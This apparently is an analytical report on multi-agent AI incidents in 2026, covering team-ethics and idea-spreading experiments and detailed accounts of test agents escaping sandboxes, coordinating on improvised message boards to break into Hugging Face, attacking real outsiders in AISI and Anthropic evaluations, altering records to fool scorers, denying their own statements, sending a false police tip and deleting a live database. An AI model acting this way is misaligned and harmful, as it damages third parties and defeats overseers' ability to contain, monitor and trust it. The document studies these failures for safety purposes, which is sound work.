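| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
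| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings. In news recommendation, single agents and teams became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was about as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's models showed no similar gap, but this is not very reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and teams using GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working together.

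Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases where a model follows its developer's principles when working alone but not in a team, and their evidence supports this. They chose tasks in which good behaviour costs money, so we can infer little about ordinary work from the size of the gap between the two settings.

### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when somebody tries to corrupt a team of agents, which nobody did in the ethics experiments. In the paper, a "mind virus" is an idea that leads an agent to pass it on to others. The researchers put six agents on a shared programming project and instructed one of them to spread a belief. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the view that AI should dominate people. Another model had refined the instructions over many rounds to help them spread.

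The harmless beliefs spread more easily. Belief in AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Converted agents often discussed isolating those that had not converted, but seriously harmful actions were rare.

A second set-up tested whether an idea could spread further. Two agents met briefly, then kept only their files, not their conversation, for the next meeting. An idea tends to spread if each agent that holds it passes it on to more than one other agent on average. Ideas that prompted a specific action were passed on in 55% of meetings when the agent had written the idea into its own standing instructions, so meeting two others would be enough. When the idea was only in the agent's other files, the rate was 17%, and the agent would need to meet six others. Preventing agents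 from editing their own standing instructions should slow the spread considerably.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas was an even simpler defence and worked better. It made agents almost completely immune, even after Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to refine the ideas against it. Some warned agents persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the idea. The same methods of spreading ideas failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful.

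The researchers conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. They optimised their ideas mainly for two small, fast models, so a determined attacker might do better. The warning is also easiest to write when somebody knows what to warn about, but during the attack on Hugging Face, behaviour spread among OpenAI's test agents without anyone planning it.

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied a way for a bias to spread between agents that a warning or a message filter would probably miss. Some numbers happen to be linked to unrelated preferences inside a model, so an agent told to love a particular number may also name lions, for example, as its favourite animal more often. The researchers gave such a number to the first of six agents in a chain and let the agents exchange messages that never mentioned the animal. On average, the first agent then named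 lions as its favourite about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth did so about twice as often.

The effect on honesty was tiny. In a chain of three agents answering questions about common misconceptions, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers chosen to make the model more truthful with numbers chosen to make it less so. Average accuracy differed by 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Talking about either kind of number lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% to between 71% and 74%. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaces "viral misalignment" in the subtitle with the milder "subliminal biases", which suits these results better.

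The models were also small and dated from 2024. The links between numbers and preferences differ from model to model, so a group of different models should block this route. However, mixing models did nothing to stop the belief in the contact list.

### Newer models and real conditions

Some of these problems arise when agents misjudge what other agents know or want, and these problems have lessened in newer Claude models. Mythos 5 negotiates more truces, catches more lies and listens better to the agent with the decisive fact. These improvements may come as much from training as from greater ability, and the comparisons mostly cover one company's models. More capable models are not always better at resisting ideas that spread between agents. GPT-5.4 resisted belief in AI dominance on the programming project but was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to the ideas that prompted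 actions.

Unlike a mistake, price-fixing helps an agent that has been told to maximise profit, so there is little reason to expect a more capable model to do less of it. Keppo and colleagues found the same general pattern when they switched to the more capable GPT-5-mini. Developers or users would have to discourage price-fixing deliberately. Anthropic has not reported whether newer models make fewer identical choices.

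These experiments cannot show how often the problems occur in ordinary use, because the experimenters supplied the conflict, the liar or the idea that spread. They also left out protections that a careful company would have, such as limits on access. In other ways, the trials were less demanding than real use. Most ended within hours, while a company's agents may work together for months and build on each other's notes.

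AI Village is closer to those conditions and has grown to 27 agents that run eight hours a day. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed it as an outside observer and found that mistakes like the one with the contact list continued. In one case, the agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist and interpreted people's corrections as gaslighting. In another, a charity politely rejected a tool the agents had built to check who qualifies for benefits. After many retellings, agents were telling outsiders that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

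Kozobarich also describes a game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the public chat that it was that day's secret saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but Sonnet's confident denial led the group to doubt it. Agents could be led to doubt labels showing where a file came from in the same way, so it may be safer for the harness to enforce the labels than to rely on agents to believe them.

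## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, roughly 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI had given each agent its own test question and meant it to work alone, with no access to the internet or to the other agents. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

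Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a second account the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days of work in OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They focused on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July, while OpenAI's report starts in the spring.

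### The test and its shared service

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI runs the test to find out the most a model can do, so it switches off the filters its products use to block hacking. That left the sandbox as the main barrier between the agents and systems outside the test.

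Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access. But all of them could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. There, an agent could see traces of what other agents were doing.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, with its safeguards reduced.

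### Two months of warnings

The problem began in training, weeks before the July tests. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file put a note in the store asking others to upload it. By 13 May, more agents had found such notes and were adding their own. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, and for one of them, staff had forgotten to upload the file the agent needed, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026).

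By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet through the store, partly by using tips from this improvised message board. Other agents, in unrelated training, found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. Around the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and others reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.

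On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and it continued. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down.

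The outage got a stronger response. Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or grasp its importance, although colleagues had noticed it in May and again in June. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

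### From a new message board to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the public internet minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC). By that evening they had opened new message boards in the rebuilt store. The most important board began when an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there.

On 9 July, agents took over a customer's test system hosted by the cloud computing company Modal and later used the system as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 more exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them.

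The attack escalated early on Saturday, 11 July, when an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Shortly after 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the group had administrator-level access to several clusters of servers. By the end, agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

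About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the main board between 8 and 13 July. That is at most about 6%, assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly ten a minute. A person spending 15 seconds on each would need about 290 hours to read them all.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously. By that morning, all 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. The investigators don't know what ended most of the attack, but they guess that some outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

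OpenAI had still not noticed its agents' attack when Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

An alert on 19 July finally exposed the connection. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, which agents had also begun attacking. Some of these agents ran a different unreleased model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

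The damage at Hugging Face was limited. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, but agents did take private data and make changes to its systems. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions at Hugging Face failed, and that an employee who worked on the investigation found the agent had only simulated destructive commands to cloud services.

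Safeguards on other companies' models also slowed the defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open model on its own servers instead.

### How one agent came to assign work

Within hours of opening the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether the flag came from the intended flaw. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had. Much of what the group did over the next few days was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check.

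About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The first agent was running low on budget and handed over its notes. The new agent wrote that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that could be traced to the new agent.

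No person or program had put this agent in charge, and it had not launched the other agents. The agents accepted instructions from unfamiliar agents, which were mostly copies of the same model.

The resulting organization was less orderly than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Other agents, not the successor, were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and only 25 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time gave an assignment as one of their reasons. Agents invented rules for holding or vetoing each other's actions, but one gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents started using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were.

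Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary accompanying the technical report, describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Under Claude Code's rules, that message would not have counted as approval.

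### Agents that gave up their own tasks

An agent that had seen the flag for its task considered itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to find the flag in its record and fail it. When an experiment might end the run of the agent that performed it, agents acting as recruiters looked for a poisoned agent, or one low on budget, to perform it.

In one early case, an agent agreed to try something that might crash its system, said it would report back, and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents warned the board not to repeat the experiment. Another agent volunteered, then tried to delay by two hours. A peer told it that the results would save "hundreds" and asked it to keep its promise. The volunteer's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, but the investigators could not confirm this.

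These agents often thought they had little to lose. One wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero", so sacrifice was rational. The agent that proposed one of the experiments withdrew when its turn came because it judged the risk to its score too high. But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding.

The group could learn things that no single agent could. OpenAI shuts an agent down once it submits its work, so an agent working alone never sees how the scorer treats its submission. In the group, some agents submitted early and arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others. This is strong evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group is able to do. It is weaker evidence that the group was effective, because the group never fooled the scorer in the period the investigators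 studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Many agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work, mainly to fool the automated scorer.

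No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. This is evidence against the idea that agents in a group will report each other, but it was not a fair test, because the agents had no obvious way to report anything, and one noted that there was no user to notify.

### The causes OpenAI names

Of the causes OpenAI gives, the presence of unsolved tasks has the clearest numerical support. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

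Persistence made the problem worse. The research model rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can use. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, but this doesn't prove that persistence itself leads to misconduct, since an agent that runs longer also has more time to come across a message board.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library it was not allowed to see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward. Such probing of systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed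 to the research model.

The last cause is a habit of unauthorised communication that may have come from training with sub-agents. OpenAI trains its models to delegate and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other channels, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Over the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from the official tool, but this remains a plausible guess because it reports no comparison with a model trained without the tool.

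The missed warnings may also have contributed to these causes. The agents that built the July boards ran a model that had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. Because these were left open, the model had more chances to be rewarded for using them during training.

### Answers or the scorer

The two investigations differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, on 21 July, it described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its technical report still emphasizes the agents' search for solutions online.

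Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were trying to understand the scorer. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents had several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
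|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the top two categories overlap, since another agent's transcript might show how the scorer worked. Their explanation still fits the events better, because the agents already had a way to produce the flags. OpenAI comes close to agreeing in its own summary, where it says that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

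The difference affects what would have prevented the attack. Keeping answers off every website the agents could reach would have done little to remove their motive, because they didn't want only answers. Telling the agents that the scorer checked only the flag might have prevented the break-in, but then they could have submitted flags they hadn't earned, and OpenAI would have overestimated their hacking ability.

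Models may already have passed some ExploitGym tasks in unintended ways. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, yet there were only 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had earned credit for some impossible tasks by other means.

The accounts also differ on how unusual the attack was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that came from a rare combination of events, but its own timeline makes that hard to accept. The July attack was on a new scale, but the behaviour behind it had appeared earlier. Agents gained administrator control of the package store on 26 June, 13 July and 19 July, and they had been using strangers' Hugging Face credentials since May. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had shown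 a general tendency to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. The second objection is fair for the technical report, but the summary includes many quotations.

### What six days could not settle

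OpenAI initially planned for the outside investigators to spend two days on site. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which later turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set. Their final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board. If the investigation had ended after two days, it would have missed most of the activity. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but the fuller investigation depended on its choice to do so.

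Even with the full set, the investigators could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI is almost the only source on these subjects, and the investigators neither saw its technical report in advance nor checked its claims.

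OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that no redaction affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their findings.

The evidence was too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. The agents' behaviour may have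 been worse than the investigators describe if the model judges agents like itself too leniently. They also suspect it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, in which case the behaviour was less alarming than described.

### Switched-off safeguards and missed warnings

One reading of the attack is that it shows a need to contain dangerous tests better but provides little evidence about the agents people use, including whether their safeguards are falling behind. OpenAI had deliberately removed the hacking filters, and the tests also lacked the instructions and automated action review that its products have. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's later tests suggest that its product safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, a claim that a later section examines.

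That is a reasonable defence of the products, but it doesn't excuse the failure of the sandbox. OpenAI had left the sandbox on, and it mattered more than usual because the other protections were gone. Agents still got past it in May, June and July. The tests also involved some of OpenAI's most capable models. If a developer removes protections to find out what a new model can do, the model may be at its most dangerous before any customer has used it.

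At first, people could keep up with the agents. Staff saw the message board in May and understood what it was in June, then had ten days to act before the tests restarted. The failures were in passing on warnings and in deciding to let a run continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The agents' speed mattered much more after 8 July, when they took less than a week to get from a new message board to Hugging Face's internal systems.

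There is also some evidence that OpenAI put its schedule ahead of safety. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September. It says that two employees emailed executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and added no new protections. The Times saw messages describing the employees' concerns, but the excerpt does not include OpenAI's account. If the employees' account is right, it supports the premise that competition weakens safety checks, though companies also set deadlines for internal reasons.

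OpenAI already had the kind of monitoring those employees wanted. It used chain-of-thought monitors on most of its staff's coding agents and on many of its training runs, but it had not connected the monitors to these tests.

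## Other incidents in testing and in ordinary use

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but most other incidents reported by developers and users involved one agent working alone. Some of the failures at OpenAI may therefore have had little to do with agents working together. An agent with an impossible task, an open route to the internet and no live monitoring can reach someone else's systems without help from other agents.

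### A government test that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with agents based on seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, directed at real people and organisations. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one running GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

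Most of the 19 came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

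AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' hacking filters and opened the internet so that agents could download tools. The sandbox was on, and no agent tried to break out of it. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models with safety training needed the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task was impossible within the rules. This mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

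The runs had no live monitoring. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI also says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. This directly supports the premise that safeguards fit the previous generation of agents.

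The case also involved unplanned cooperation between agents. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's test agents had done something similar on a far larger scale, so the behavior is not limited to one developer's models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them. If each had about nine runs, a model as prone to such actions as Mythos 5 would still have had a 12% chance of taking none.

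### Four cases at Anthropic

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its past hacking tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three among 141,006 runs, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth turned up in August, in transcripts the first search had missed.

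Anthropic had told all of these agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment built by an outside partner gave them access. The usual hacking filters were off, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Each agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, then entered an outsider's system and read one person's data | The agent ran out of budget |
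| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and copied user records | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then entered an unrelated company's system | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

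The software registry removed the Mythos 5 package in under an hour, but the other safeguards were much slower. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by its July report, and neither had noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 case from January went undiscovered for about seven months.

That case is also unusual because the agent tried to quit. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic later tested a working exit on the internal research model by telling it that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then abandoned the task every time, within four turns of losing its target. A working exit is easy to provide and might have prevented two of the four cases.

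### From an open connection to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the agents that they were in a simulation, so they could arguably be excused for treating real systems as part of it. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped by itself.

By 9 September, Anthropic had come to blame two faults in the models as well as the open connection. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The second was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

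The case against Mythos 5 rests on several experiments. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the agent committed to publishing the package, adding more signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the agent said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It gave up its original plan only when Anthropic stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

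When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the task's scope, the agent stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. If instructions lose their effect this quickly in ordinary delegation, a limit that an orchestrator states once in a task message may have little effect by the sub-agent's hundredth action. But these replays began with an agent that was already going wrong, and a limit stated at the start might stay effective for longer.

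Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated the attack as authorized. When the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, the rate at which the model engaged the system fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were read-only.

The most encouraging part of the July report was that the internal research model had stopped. When Anthropic replayed the point at which it stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, though it may well have stopped eventually in the others. The original stop was therefore at least partly luck, although it had looked like a trait of the newest model.

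Anthropic identified a training decision that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, though it found no definite root cause. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. It left these tasks out of the other version because it suspected they made the model lazy. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it despite slightly worse alignment results. Anthropic now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake.

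This is modest evidence for the premise about competition. Anthropic doesn't mention pressure from rivals, but it weakened a safeguard to make a product more appealing.

### Whether newer models would do the same

Anthropic and AISI each simulated these incidents to see how other models would behave. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, which also included faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In a separate test with ordinary programming jobs, Anthropic counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

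| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful action | Anthropic: sandbox escape attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | not tested | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not tested | not tested |
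| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not tested | not tested |

Mythos 5 did much worse than the other models in both hacking tests. The two tests gave different results for how much its successors have improved. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked an outsider in AISI's scenarios, but it did something severely harmful in a third of Anthropic's, which is no better than the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The tests' different definitions explain some of this gap. Anthropic's automated tester also tries to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates it found are probably too high.

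Anthropic's own figures contradict its claim that Mythos 5 was the worst of its production models in every replication. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, and no production model attacked in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, and it attacked in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding cheating in training helped cause the real attack.

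The simulations can make agents look more or less dangerous than they are. In Anthropic's hacking test, agents did severe harm only when they believed, correctly, that the environment or the people in it were fake, so the harm is less worrying than it looks from the percentages. But a model may behave better when it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 voiced this suspicion in only 2% of runs and that later Anthropic models did so much more often, so they can't tell whether the later models are safer or just better at recognising a test.

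When they held back, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score of 0% may reflect a lack of ability rather than good behaviour. The rates for OpenAI's models are consistent with this, rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

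Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the real incident with new facts in the agent's notes. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 generally said, when asked, that the attack would hurt a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked under conditions in which they said an attack would do harm. An agent's answer to a question about its plan is therefore poor evidence of what it will do next.

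### Government websites and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases of agents running commands on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases significantly less severe than its four earlier ones.

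The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had assigned it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and used the page's form to send the police an invented tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description.

The agent's written instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its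 unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the agent sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Mae Anderson, Associated Press, 2026) describes a separate case in which an agent submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

Sending the police tip took little ability. Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, and filling in a web form is about the simplest thing an agent can do. The failure occurred because the list of forbidden actions omitted this one. A tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented it without anyone having to anticipate every bad use.

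Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had already built a check after the earlier cases that blocks escape attempts as they happen, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI is also adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. These responses show that developers and testers do restore checks after incidents, which counts against the strongest version of the argument about competition, although they did so only after agents had reached outsiders.

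### A deleted database

The best-known accident in ordinary use happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, who published an account of the accident, was using Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work on a test version of PocketOS's system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

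The volume held the live database and its recent backups. Crane said that the deletion took nine seconds and that the newest separate backup was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS's safety rules for the agent were only written instructions. The company had created the key for a much narrower purpose, but it could delete anything in the account. Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. Crane discovered the loss almost at once, but the data was already gone.

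Experienced users tend to interrupt agents instead of approving each action. This works when an agent is slowly going wrong, but not when it does all its damage in nine seconds with a single call. Either limiting the agent to the permissions its task required or having a person approve any deletion would have prevented this, without a better model.

### Sub-agents in an espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The operators divided the work among Claude sub-agents. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

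The attackers' agents were working in an ordinary commercial product with its safeguards on. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for about ten days, banning accounts as it went. The agents overstated their findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check their work.

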